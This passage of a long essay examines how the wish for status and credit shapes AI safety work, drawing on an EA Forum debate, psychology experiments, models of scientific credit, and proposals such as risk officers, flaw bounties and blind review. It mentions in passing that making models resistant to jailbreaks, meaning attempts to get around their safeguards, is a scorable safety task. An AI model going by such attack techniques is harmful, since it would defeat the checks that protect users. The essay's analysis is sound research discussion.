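Yudkowsky adds that this is never exactly true in practice. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against the claim, and you can't find missing evidence by checking the evidence you were given. Motives can create the same problem. A commenter on his essay *The Genetic Fallacy* imagines a drug company scientist who works honestly and carefully to show that a drug doesn't cause one feared side effect. Because everyone is thinking about that side effect, nobody looks for others, and the drug turns out to have one, even though every step of the published argument could be correct.

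A plan for making AI safe usually includes claims that outsiders can't check, such as the researcher's estimate that it has a 2% chance of disaster rather than 10%, or her assurance that she looked hard for other ways it could fail. Her motives affect how far they should trust those claims. Outsiders can check other parts, such as proofs and experiments, and if the results hold up, it doesn't matter how badly she wanted to be admired.

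Some proposals also depend on what the people who make them will do later. If a founder argues that he should build AGI first because he will use it for everyone's benefit, the plan depends on his motives, so it is not a fallacy to ask about them. When Musk promised that his control of OpenAI would be temporary, Sutskever and Brockman had good reason to ask how much control mattered to him.

Critics can often make a useful point about power without guessing about motives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo called the AI safety community structurally power-seeking because of what its members do. One can test that claim by counting grants and appointments, and the community would have to answer it even if all its members had good motives.

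### Can anyone test a status explanation?

To discount an adviser's word for status-seeking, the foundation needs some way to tell that she seeks status. In December 2023, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether explanations based on status-seeking are scientific. Chappell (2023) started the discussion by arguing in *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* that very few people care about the general good as such. Dai replied that, from an evolutionary point of view, people have morality so that they can win their local status game, or at least not lose it. He found it surprising that anyone tries to be impartial. He added that people avoid thinking openly about status because they look better if they seem to do everything for its own sake.

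Forum member JWS objected that "status" seemed to be a "magic word that can explain anything and everything". JWS thought Dai was dangerously close to treating both talk and silence about status as evidence for his theory, since he could explain the silence as self-deception.

A group's discussion of status and its silence about status can't both be evidence that it cares a lot about status. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that it does, and hearing its members discuss status would raise your estimate to 70%. If they don't discuss it, your estimate has to fall below 50%, because otherwise you should have started with a higher one. Dai could reasonably say that his theory predicts silence, but then open discussion would have to count against it.

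Dai accepted that JWS was right to be wary and that the subject wasn't well studied. He said his main evidence was behaviour that seemed hard to explain without status: moral codes differ greatly between communities, people sometimes abandon their values without having heard a new argument, and whole communities sometimes become extreme for no apparent intellectual reason.

Another member, titotal, thought status explained only a fairly small part of this. People grow up in different cultures, and most of them sincerely believe what they learned there. They fail to live up to their values because they have other desires, as when someone who thinks eating meat is wrong craves a burger and eats it anyway. A group can become extreme because its moderates leave, which makes the remaining members more extreme on average and drives out the next most moderate.

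A fourth participant, prisonpent, objected to Dai's evolutionary claim, and Dai admitted he had put it too strongly. In prisonpent's view, people support impartial kindness partly because they think it is correct, partly because it feels good and partly because the people around them respect it. The last reply in *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* calls this "a complex mix of reasons" and says nobody could work out the mix for everyone at once.

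Researchers can find out whether status matters without knowing all of people's motives. They could change how much admiration a choice brings, keep everything else the same, and see how many people choose differently. In the same way, an economist can measure how much less bread people buy when the price rises without knowing all their reasons for eating it.

To test whether grantmakers' choices are influenced by a desire for status, experimenters could first ask their colleagues which of ten proposals they would admire someone for supporting. The grantmakers would then rank the ten, after a randomly chosen half were told that colleagues would see their names beside their rankings. If grantmakers want status, the admired proposals should place higher in the public rankings than in the anonymous ones. People might also think harder about a ranking they may have to defend, but extra care alone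 wouldn't lead them to favour the admired proposals unless those were better.

That experiment would miss people who have already deceived themselves, because they would give the same ranking in private. To detect self-deception, experimenters could recruit specialists to assess a new plan and tell half of them, again chosen at random, that they will be named as co-authors if it goes ahead. If the future co-authors privately give a lower chance of disaster than the others do, the prospect of credit has probably changed what they believe. Random assignment would rule out the explanation that only optimists write plans.

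Researchers could test titotal's explanation by tracking individual members' views over time. If a community becomes extreme only because moderates leave, the people who stay should hold much the same views as before. If members are competing for respect, their own views should change, especially in the direction that wins approval.

Predictions are also more convincing when people make them before the outcome is known. Dai warns that a movement against AI-driven manipulation would make its members overconfident about their own solutions. That prediction could turn out to be false, but it would be a better test if he also said how much more confident than outside experts the members would be, and by what year.

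The most useful cases are those where the admired choice and the altruistic choice differ, as they might when someone decides whether to leave a fashionable problem for an obscure one. A researcher who discovers that her own famous method fails faces a similar choice. If researchers took much longer to publish failures of their own methods than equally serious failures of other people's, that would be some evidence that reputation matters. But they might also be protecting their funding, so it would help to look separately at researchers with secure jobs.

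### Everyone can accuse everyone

Almost any view about AI wins somebody's admiration, so people on every side can accuse the others of wanting status. In March 2023 an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel that followed between people who worry mainly about uncontrollable AI and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination. Some of the first group dismissed the ethics researchers' concerns as arguments about status. Some ethics researchers replied that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone.

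*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* rejects these stereotypes, but accepts that talk of extinction helps AI companies recruit because it sounds important and prestigious. It also quotes someone worried about extinction who said people with that view were mocked and had their job prospects damaged. Both could be true, since the same opinion can impress engineers at a company and embarrass a professor at a university.

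The two groups also disagreed about whether attention to extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* argues that this may or may not be true and that we have to look at the evidence to find out. An ethics researcher could be jealous of the attention others get and still be right that it cost her field money.

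In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that longtermist ethics "conveniently" focuses on risks that don't threaten AI companies' profits. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. But many people want a pause because they fear extinction, and a pause would directly threaten those profits. One could also say that AlgorithmWatch conveniently favours the problems it works on, but that wouldn't answer its argument that forecasts of AGI are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies. Readers can assess that argument for themselves.

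Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are just as easy to accuse of seeking status. One example of accelerationist rhetoric, according to Loi and colleagues, is Hassabis's claim that AI's benefits for the climate will far outweigh the energy it uses. A critic could say that he wants to be remembered as the man who solved climate change, or could test the claim by comparing the energy AI uses with the emissions it has helped to avoid. Campaigners for a pause may enjoy applause at protests and the thought that history will prove them right, but that is no reason to doubt that AI is dangerous.

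People who accuse others of seeking status can gain status themselves, because they look perceptive and seem not to be seeking it. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. Yudkowsky advises being especially suspicious of such charges when they target beliefs you already dislike.

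A fair accuser would discount both sides equally. Suppose the foundation's credit-seeking adviser endorses a plan, and an equally biased opponent, who condemns 90 of every 100 bad plans and 70 of every 100 good ones, condemns it. If they judged independently, their opinions cancel out exactly, and the chance that the plan is good returns to 50%. The foundation will have to find someone who can check the plan.

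## Does it help or hurt to talk openly about status?

If the adviser told the foundation that she hoped to share the credit, it could correctly discount her praise. But she has good reasons to keep quiet. A movement whose members constantly examined one another's motives might also be miserable to work in. Whether openness does any good probably depends on what people say and about whom.

The adviser could admit her own motive, or a critic could accuse her of it. A colleague could point out that the foundation rewards advisers for finding exciting plans, without claiming to know what any of them wants. Or a psychologist could study status in general without mentioning the foundation. Most of the experimental evidence applies to admissions and accusations.

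### Why people avoid the subject

*Status Is a Four-Letter Word* (Kim and Pettit, 2015) reports six studies in which participants consistently said they strove for status less than other people did. This can't be true of people in general, so participants must have understated their own striving or overestimated everyone else's. The gap was smaller among those who cared less about the impression they made, and among those less able to manage it. Kim and Pettit conclude that people see status-seeking as shameful and actively hide it. But the gap didn't disappear in these groups, so some participants may have believed what they said.

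Pettit told Forbes that other people don't like it when we strive for status, and that we don't admit this to ourselves, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Nathan Pettit discusses his research on status-seeking* (2015). Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, tested the first claim. They had 164 employees each name seven colleagues, then rate three of them, picked at random, on how much they wanted status and how much the employee respected them. The third of colleagues who seemed to want status most averaged 4.46 out of 7 for respect, compared with about 4.9 for the other two-thirds. A larger survey of 352 employees also found that people had less respect for colleagues who seemed to want status more. This link was nearly three times as strong for female colleagues as for male ones.

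Choi and Anderson found that participants gave less status to a colleague who wanted it, even when the colleague's behaviour was the same. They asked 606 people to imagine a colleague called Kevin or Katherine, who was hard-working, pleasant and willing to make sacrifices for the organisation. Some read that a desire for status drove this behaviour, some read that a desire for achievement did, and some read nothing about motives. Keeping the behaviour the same was meant to rule out the possibility that people simply assume colleagues they already dislike are status-seekers. Across the research, people who wanted status seemed to receive less of it mainly because they looked selfish, not because they looked incompetent.

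So people who want status have reason to hide that they want it, and they seem to know this. In research that Lab Manager describes, participants who were trying to look cooperative were much less likely to choose a profile picture showing luxury clothes.

Like Simler and Hanson, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers think that self-deception makes people more convincing. They argued in 2011 that people who believe their own story don't show the nervousness or strain of a liar. On their account, a researcher can deceive herself without secretly believing the truth, just by looking for flaws in her plan until she feels satisfied and then stopping. The main objection is that liars hardly need this defence, because people in experiments can tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these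 experiments used strangers who had little at stake and couldn't ask questions. Colleagues who work together for years have a much better chance of catching a lie.

Even someone who looks honestly for her own bias may miss it. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people thought they were less prone to various biases than the average American, and called this the bias blind spot. Pronin's explanation is that we judge other people's bias by what they do, but look for our own by examining our thoughts, which don't reveal it. Critics can reply that many people really are less biased than average, and that such studies show a group is too sure of itself without showing which of its members are wrong.

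A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence that someone has no status motive. Openness can also achieve only so much, because people can admit only the motives they have noticed.

### Admitting your own motive

Someone who does good for selfish reasons can end up with a worse reputation than someone who does no good at all. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) had people read about a man who volunteered for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality at 4.75 on a nine-point scale, while those who read that she worked at a coffee shop rated it at 5.62. A third group read both stories, rated the two men about equally, and recognised that the one at the shelter had done more good. So people seem to make this mistake mainly when they have nothing to compare the good deed with.

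In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated another of these experiments with a representative sample of 501 Americans and found a larger effect than the original. A shop owner who gave millions to a children's hospital for good publicity scored 5.28 for likeability and ethics, while one who spent the same money on advertising scored 6.76. Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive, although the story didn't mention him lying.

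This reaction can hurt the cause as well as the person. Newman and Cain describe Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years while he earned nearly $400,000 a year. The company collapsed after the public learned of his pay, and Pallotta said that donations from one annual event fell from $71 million to $11 million. In one of their experiments, people imagined hiring a fundraiser and chose between one who took a share of the proceeds and one who charged less but usually raised less. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 to avoid the fundraiser who took a share, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a company.

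In all of these stories, someone else revealed the selfish motive, so the results may not mean that altruists should keep quiet about what they gain. In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) tested what happens when people reveal the motive themselves. He argues that we reserve praise, trust and status for people who sacrifice something to help others, and that anyone who seems to claim these rewards without a sacrifice looks like a cheat. If so, people who openly give up their claim to the rewards should escape the penalty.

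In one of his experiments, with 798 people, each man told the woman at his interview that he was only there because he wanted to date her. The man at the shelter scored 5.07 and the man at the coffee shop 5.09, compared with 4.63 and 5.33 when they hid this from her. Honesty removed the penalty for doing good, but partly by lowering the score of the man at the coffee shop.

Another experiment, with 1,195 people, used a character whose mixed motives are closer to a real altruist's. Alex owns a small drug company and wants to raise money for a drug that should earn her $7 million. She also plans to give the drug free to poor people. Participants rated her morality at 6.32 when she told investors about the free drugs but not the profit, and at 7.99 when she told them about both. A version of Alex who wanted only the profit and said so scored 7.45.

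Hafenbrädl also tested whether admissions affect trust when real money is at stake. He gave 1,522 people 30 cents each and let them send any part of it to a partner. He tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Before choosing how much to send, most participants learned how their partner had responded to a request to donate a bonus to charity, and what the partner chose to tell them about it.

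| What the sender learned about the partner | Average change in the amount sent, in cents |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a donation | +1.1 |
| Donated at once and said so | +0.9 |
| Donated only after an offer of a larger bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 |
| Refused to donate and didn't mention it | −4.6 |
| Donated only after an offer of a larger bonus, and mentioned only the donation | −5.6 |
| Refused to donate and said so | −6.8 |

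These donors lost only about half as much trust if they admitted the bonus. But people who admitted a plain refusal lost even more trust, so honesty doesn't always help. It seems to help people who would otherwise be taking credit they don't deserve.

A researcher who wants fame is in a harder position than Alex, because she would have to confess to wanting the rewards that people reserve for the selfless. In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, 401 people at a European business school read about good deeds such as giving blood, each with a different motive. When the person wanted praise, liking, trust or status, participants judged them 1.44 points less moral on average than someone who had merely bought two novels or gone for a hike. They were much kinder to people who gave in order to feel good. Here too, participants learned the motive from the story rather than from a confession. Nobody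 in these experiments admitted to wanting status, though the volunteer came close when he told the woman that he wanted to date her.

If Hafenbrädl is right, the researcher's admission should work best when she also gives up some credit, which she wouldn't do by just saying that she'd love to be famous. She could instead say, "I'd love this plan to be the one that works, so please don't praise it until somebody else has checked my estimate of the risk."

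Altruists may also fear other people's reactions more than they need to. *Prediction Bias in Altruistic Display* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments in China with 1,362 people. In one, some participants imagined announcing on social media that they had given blood, and predicted how virtuous a colleague would think them. Others imagined being the colleague and rated the donor. The donors expected 5.28 out of 7, but the colleagues gave 6.12. When the donor had kept the post private and the colleague came across it by accident, donors expected 5.74 and colleagues gave 5.77. So donors underestimated how virtuous they would seem only when they had announced the donation.

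In another of these experiments, seventy people actually did a good deed, recording a poem for people with impaired sight, and they too expected listeners to rate them lower than listeners did. In a third experiment, colleagues who saw a blood donor's post moderately suspected the donor of wanting to show off (3.62 out of 7) but still rated the donor's morality at 6.14. This suggests people can tolerate mixed motives in someone who has clearly done some good.

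But showing a good deed is different from confessing a bad motive for it. Wang and colleagues found that observers judged donors favourably partly because they saw more altruism in them than the donors expected. Admitting such a motive might remove that impression. The study also covered only everyday kindness by ordinary people, and observers may be less forgiving of a famous founder.

Even if people react mildly, those who admit a status motive give an advantage to those who don't. When the foundation thought its adviser equally likely to be disinterested or seeking credit, her endorsement raised the chance that a plan was good to 67%. Suppose half of the credit-seekers now start admitting it. An endorsement from one of them raises the chance only to 56%. Two-thirds of the advisers who admit nothing are now disinterested, so the foundation should expect them to endorse about 37 of 100 bad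 plans instead of 45, and their endorsement raises the chance to

90 ÷ (90 + 36.7) = 71%

The foundation makes better decisions on average, but the credit-seekers who kept quiet gain influence at the expense of those who were honest. Women might lose more than men by admitting that they want credit, if the pattern among the employees Choi and Anderson studied also applies to such admissions. These are reasons for institutions to ask everybody the same questions instead of relying on people to volunteer their motives.

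### Accusing somebody else

In Choi and Anderson's experiment, Kevin and Katherine both did what an admirable colleague would do, but a sentence about their motives was enough to lower their standing. An accusation of status-seeking can therefore damage a rival even if the accuser finds no fault in her work. The rival will also find it hard to clear her name, because a guilty person would deny the charge too, and a generous act could be another bid for admiration.

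Accusers can look bad too, because people tend to dislike those who seem to look down on them morally. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students about vegetarians. On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. When asked for three words they associated with vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior gave more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

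In a second study, Minson and Monin had 255 students rate vegetarians, but first asked half of them to consider how vegetarians would judge them. That half gave slightly less favourable ratings, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. They also supported meat-eating slightly less, but this difference was not statistically significant. If that second difference is real, people can resent a critic and still be slightly influenced by the criticism.

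A person who accuses others of wanting status implies that she is above it, so her listeners may react as the meat-eaters did. She might do better to talk about consequences. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019) report in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* that people expected more reproach from a vegan who cited moral duty than from one who cited consequences, and liked the first vegan less. Listeners may be more willing to consider a warning that a plan might be riskier than its author thinks than a warning that its author is vain, and the first warning is also easier to check.

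Sometimes, though, people need to ask about motives, as Sutskever and Brockman did when Musk wanted control of OpenAI. They admitted their own mixed motives in the same email, so it was hard to accuse them of thinking they were above such motives. Their candour didn't persuade Musk, but they learned something from his impatient reply about how he would react to opposition, which they needed to know before giving him control of the company.

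### Describing what a group rewards

Colleagues can discuss what their group rewards without deciding who is vain. If a field gives its best jobs to people who announce grand plans, even someone who sincerely loves grand plans can agree that this is a problem. The group could then change what it rewards. This is the strongest practical reason for openness, because a group can't correct for an incentive that nobody will mention.

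Nobody has tested whether people take this kind of criticism better than a personal accusation. Minson and Monin's study gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its students resented vegetarians for judging meat-eaters as a group before any vegetarian had spoken to them. Speakers would presumably cause less offence if they included themselves in the criticism, saying "we reward this, and I've benefited from it" rather than "you people reward this".

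Openness about rewards could also make good deeds seem less admirable, and so give people less reason to do them. Economists asked 161 Princeton students to press two keys repeatedly for up to five minutes, raising a little money for charity with each pair of presses. Some students had to tell the others afterwards what they had raised and earned, and the rest could keep it private. Among those working for the Red Cross, students in the public group pressed an average of 900 pairs and those in the private group 517. When students could also earn as much for themselves as they raised, the private average rose to 737, but the public average was 814, not significantly different from 900. The economists argue that pay makes a good deed less impressive because onlookers can't tell whether the person is doing it for charity or for the money.

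Something similar could happen if everyone in AI safety learned that people who take a pay cut tend to get influential posts later. Pay cuts would then impress people less, and fewer people might take them. That would do harm if the pay cuts let small organisations hire good researchers, but not if they were mostly for show. This example extrapolates well beyond the experiment, in which students earned cash rather than admiration.

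A more general worry is that frank talk about status makes people cynical. If a movement's members come to think that everyone is in it for admiration, they may trust one another less and feel foolish for making sacrifices. They may also lose a useful ideal, because people who profess to be selfless may behave better than people who don't, even if they are partly pretending. A director who claims to care only about results has to answer an employee who shows her that the results are bad. If everyone in the office has agreed that they are there for the prestige, the employee has less to appeal to.

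Silence doesn't prevent cynicism, however. Kim and Pettit's participants already believed that other people strove for status more than they did. A person who never hears her colleagues discuss their motives can go on thinking that she is sincere and they are after status. If they admitted to the same mixed motives she notices in herself, she might think no worse of them than she does now.

People's judgments also depend on the comparison they are given. When Alcala and colleagues reminded participants that the shop owner could have spent his money on advertising, which would have given nothing to charity, the donor's rating rose from 5.28 to 6.56. When they reminded others that the advertiser could have donated his money, his rating fell from 6.76 to 5.58. Newman and Cain found a similar result with a real campaign by the clothing company Gap, which gave half the profits from certain products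 to fight disease. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, people thought poorly of Gap when they read that it kept the other half, but better of it after a reminder that it didn't have to give anything.

Someone who says that a movement's members want prestige could also mention what they might otherwise be doing. A vain researcher who spends her life on AI safety compares badly with a saint, but quite well with an equally vain person who spends hers selling perfume. This comparison is fair only if the researcher's work does some good, since selling perfume would be better than pursuing a plan that makes a disaster more likely.

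### Studying status from a distance

Dai wants effective altruists to build an explicit model of how status and philosophical arguments together steer a movement, test it, and use it to make predictions. He thinks such a model might have helped them avoid some of their past mistakes and the backlashes against them. He has also suggested two ways around people's reluctance to discuss status openly.

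One option is to leave explicit analysis of status to people outside effective altruism. They wouldn't be competing for the movement's jobs and admiration, so they would have less reason to flatter its leaders or attack rivals. Members could go on discussing malaria and AI without questioning each other's motives. But outsiders would know less about what happens inside the movement, and members could easily ignore them. Outsiders would also want admiration from other people. An academic who studies effective altruists may get more attention for exposing them than for finding that they are much like everyone else.

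Dai's more ambitious suggestion is to make it generally respectable to reason openly about status. That could remove part of the penalty that keeps people quiet, and people who care about status would then have a reason to discuss it. But if a community admires whoever finds the most surprising selfish motive behind a good deed, its members will claim to find many such motives, including some that don't exist.

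Dai's suggestion could work in a community that respects people who discuss status for their accuracy rather than their cynicism. Suppose a psychologist runs the experiment on grantmakers and finds that they rank proposals the same way whether or not their colleagues can see their names. The community would have to admire her just as much for this useful result, even though it makes a much duller story than catching grantmakers showing off.

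## How can institutions make the wish for status serve good ends?

Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, and very little to someone who makes the same discovery a month later. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that scientists have long fought over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He thought they fought because science demands originality and rewards it mainly with recognition. He didn't think vanity explained the fights, because modest people joined in too, sometimes on behalf of a friend.

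### Why credit-seekers can choose projects well

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members want credit than if they all care only about truth. Suppose two researchers want to solve the same problem and can each choose approach A or approach B. Only one of the approaches can work, and there is a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. One person on the right approach has an 80% chance of finding the answer, and two people on it have a 90% chance between them.

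If each researcher picks the approach that is more likely to be right, both pick A, and they solve the problem 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. If they split up, they solve it 80% of the time, because one of them is always working on the right approach.

A researcher who wants credit has a reason to choose a different approach from her colleague's. If she joins a colleague who is already working on approach A, they are equally likely to succeed first, and her chance of getting the credit is 27%. If she works on approach B, her chance is 32% (0.4 × 0.8). She therefore chooses B, even though she thinks it will probably fail, and the community benefits because both approaches are tried.

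In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) defends giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same fact adds little to what people know, so a prize for it would reward work that society hardly needs.

Credit doesn't always spread people out enough, though. If approach A had an 80% chance of being right, a credit-seeker would get the credit 36% of the time by joining her colleague on A and only 16% of the time by working on B. Both would therefore work on A and succeed 72% of the time, compared with 80% if they split up. With these numbers, credit-seekers split up only if A's chance of being right is below 64%, while the community would gain from a split whenever that chance is below about 89%.

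Kitcher's comparison also assumes that truth-seekers ignore what their colleagues are doing. An altruist who just wanted the problem solved, no matter by whom, would move to B because that raises the chance of a solution from 54% to 80%. Effective altruists often advise one another to look for neglected problems for much the same reason. So altruists might need the incentive of credit only if they all rush to the most promising idea.

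### Haste, secrecy and fraud

When credit goes to whoever publishes first, a scientist who spends three more months checking a result may lose the credit to a rival who didn't. This rule requires scientists to publish a finished discovery to claim it, but it also gives them reason to hide a half-finished one that might help somebody else finish first.

The wish for credit is also an obvious motive for inventing results, but Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* (2017) uses a mathematical model to argue that scientists who care only about truth may commit fraud too. A chemist who is almost certain of a theory might get one result against it, think it is a fluke that would mislead her colleagues, and change it in the belief that she is bringing them closer to the truth. Bright's model doesn't show how often this happens, but it undermines the hope that scientists would report their results honestly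 if they stopped caring about credit. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone could similarly exaggerate a model's misbehavior in an experiment because she thinks governments ought to be frightened.

### Does the credit system suit AI safety?

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so AI safety could benefit if researchers seeking credit spread out across different approaches. Spreading out is much less attractive when the projects themselves can cause a disaster. If five companies each build an AGI in their own way, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%.

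Science also depends on people finding mistakes afterwards. A biologist who publishes a false result risks her reputation when others fail to repeat it, which makes her careful. But if an alignment plan fails irreversibly, its author may not lose any reputation, because there may be no one left to judge it.

Some safety work does allow quick checks. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) discusses "number-go-up tasks", which produce a score that anyone can verify. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards, is one such task. Credit should work about as well for these tasks as it does in science. But people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and frmsaul thinks it is harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. If only easily scored work brings reliable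 credit, ambitious researchers have a reason to leave the harder-to-score work to others.

When work has no objective score, a field has to rely on experts' opinions. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) reported how much ten AI safety researchers agreed about 135 research proposals. An AI model had written the proposals, so the researchers had no famous author to defer to. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

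Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same problem, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all revised judgments, but 68% among those that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance. These results suggest that a foundation unsure which plan deserves a prize can't simply leave the decision to an AI.

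Agreement between experts isn't the same as being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% would mean that q is about 0.62, and agreement of 77% would mean that it is about 0.87. Both estimates of q are too high if the researchers share a bias, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

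Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. More time would help with that, since a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. But the proposals were for four-month projects, and experts would probably find it harder to judge a plan for the next century. If they can't agree on its merit, they may reward the author's confidence or fame instead.

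### Giving people credit for finding risks

In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai proposes ways to make attention to risk part of a person's job or reputation. He suggests that organisations appoint risk management officers, or that somebody manage risk across the effective altruism community, an idea that MacAskill and Ryan Carey had already discussed. Finding a danger in a plan is a success for a risk officer, but it gives the researcher who made the plan bad news to deliver.

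Dai gives no evidence that such officers work. A lot would depend on whether the people they oversee can fire them. OpenAI's board had much more formal power than most risk officers would, yet Altman returned within five days of being fired. An officer who depends on the founder for her job may approve plans that everyone has already decided to carry out. She could also be too cautious, since people will blame her for a disaster but probably won't thank her for allowing a useful project. One could check whether she ever delays or changes a plan, and whether outside experts later agree with her reasons.

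Dai also advises altruists to regularly ask themselves and others which risks they may be overlooking or playing down. This takes very little effort, and he did it publicly for his own writing. The risks he listed included being overconfident, having readers take a good idea too far, speeding up AI's abilities more than its safety, and being the first to discuss an idea but then developing it less vigorously than somebody else would have. Dai said he was doing nothing about that last risk except thinking about it. The priority rule increases this risk, because other people have less to gain from developing an idea that already carries his name.

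A reader pointed out a risk missing from the list, that someone might publish a dangerous idea after twenty others had thought of it and wisely kept quiet. The exercise therefore turned up a new risk, but one example doesn't show that such lists change what people do. A person can write down ten risks, feel responsible and go ahead as before. Asking the question also takes time. Another reader thought this would be a good reason to skip it if altruists could be confident that their projects were safe, but didn't think such confidence was justified for most attempts to improve the long-term future.

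Dai's third suggestion is to reward people and organisations that take risk seriously, and to punish, or at least not reward, those that don't. He warns that this could easily produce "risk management theaters", in which people only appear careful, because outsiders can't see what happens inside an organisation. He would at least note obvious failures, such as having no up-to-date list of important risks or avoiding questions about them.

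Even obvious failures can be awkward to punish. Dai wrote about someone who had avoided his question about risk, then deleted the example. He thought the person was probably already trying to make their organisation more careful, and he didn't want to damage their relationship. If someone who cares this much about the problem won't name an offender, busy colleagues with jobs to protect probably won't either.

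One effective altruist told Dai that so few people ask the public for criticism that doing so makes a project look unusually risky. Asking friends in private works better, according to the same person, but people with few contacts may hear only from those who think as they do. The person suggested making public requests much more common, or setting up a separate forum for people who want to help find flaws.

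A foundation could make requests for criticism common by requiring every applicant to publish one. A request would then not be a sign that a particular project was weak. But applicants would have little reason to welcome the criticism, and some might ask friends to post mild objections that are easy to answer. The foundation could reduce this problem by choosing the critics itself and paying them whether or not they liked the plan.

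### Prizes for finding flaws

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to anyone who finds a new error in his books. Many people who earned a cheque framed it instead of cashing it, because the money is trivial but the cheque proves that they found one of Knuth's mistakes.

A prize like this could affect whether the researcher promotes her ambitious plan A or spends a year looking for flaws in other people's plans (plan B). In the invented scores, plan A brought her 10 units of credit and plan B only 2, and she chose the harmful plan A if she put a weight of more than about 0.38 on credit. If a prize raises the credit for plan B to 7, she chooses plan A only if that weight is above about 0.63.

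The prize helps much less if she has talked herself into underestimating the risk. When she put the chance of disaster at one in fifty, she thought plan A did 3.8 units of good. Even with the prize, a weight on credit of just over 0.06 is then enough to make her choose plan A. A prize for finding flaws in plan A would help more, because somebody else has to examine her estimate.

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, which are usually easy to demonstrate. It is harder to show that an assumption in a plan for AGI is doubtful, so the judges of a prize for such criticism would face the same disagreements as the researchers in *TASTE*. If they rewarded the number of objections rather than their importance, they would get many trivial ones. An organisation could also invite criticism only of minor matters, such as its newsletter, and leave out its plan to build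 AGI.

### Review without authors' names

Strong experimental evidence shows that authors' names affect expert judgment. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known author's name.

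A grantmaker who hid applicants' names could remove a large advantage that famous people have, and so some of the reward for becoming famous. But names can also help a reviewer judge whether someone can finish a project. And if a founder asks for money to build AGI and promises to use it for everyone's benefit, the reviewer needs to know who is making the promise.

Hiding names also doesn't make experts agree on merit, as their low agreement about anonymous, machine-written proposals shows. In a small field, reviewers may guess who wrote a plan from its vocabulary. Anonymity also achieves little if a committee sees the names at the final stage and chooses its friends. Grantmakers could score proposals before learning the names, record the scores, and explain in writing any decision that departs from them.

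### Promising to give up power

Winning a race is worth more if people expect the winner to keep control. In the invented race between two labs, each lab did better by being careful, whatever the other did, as long as it valued being first at less than about 29. A binding promise to hand over control could lower that value, and it might also reassure a rival that races only because it distrusts the winner.

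A promise to give up power has to bind people after they have that power, when they may no longer want to keep the promise. Musk said his control of OpenAI would be temporary, but any two of his appointees could have blocked the new directors who were supposed to dilute it. Anthropic's founders have gone further by letting a trust elect most of the board, though nobody has yet seen the trust overrule them on something important. A promise to step down "once it is safe" is weak if the person in charge decides what counts as safe. It would be harder to evade if it set a fixed date or let an outside body decide.

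Admiration can also help. People still praise George Washington for resigning his command in 1783 and going home to his farm. If founders expected to be remembered more fondly for handing over control than for keeping it, even a vain founder would have a reason to give it up. But if people praised founders just for promising to hand over control, the founders would be admired before they had given up anything.

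### Helping without being in charge

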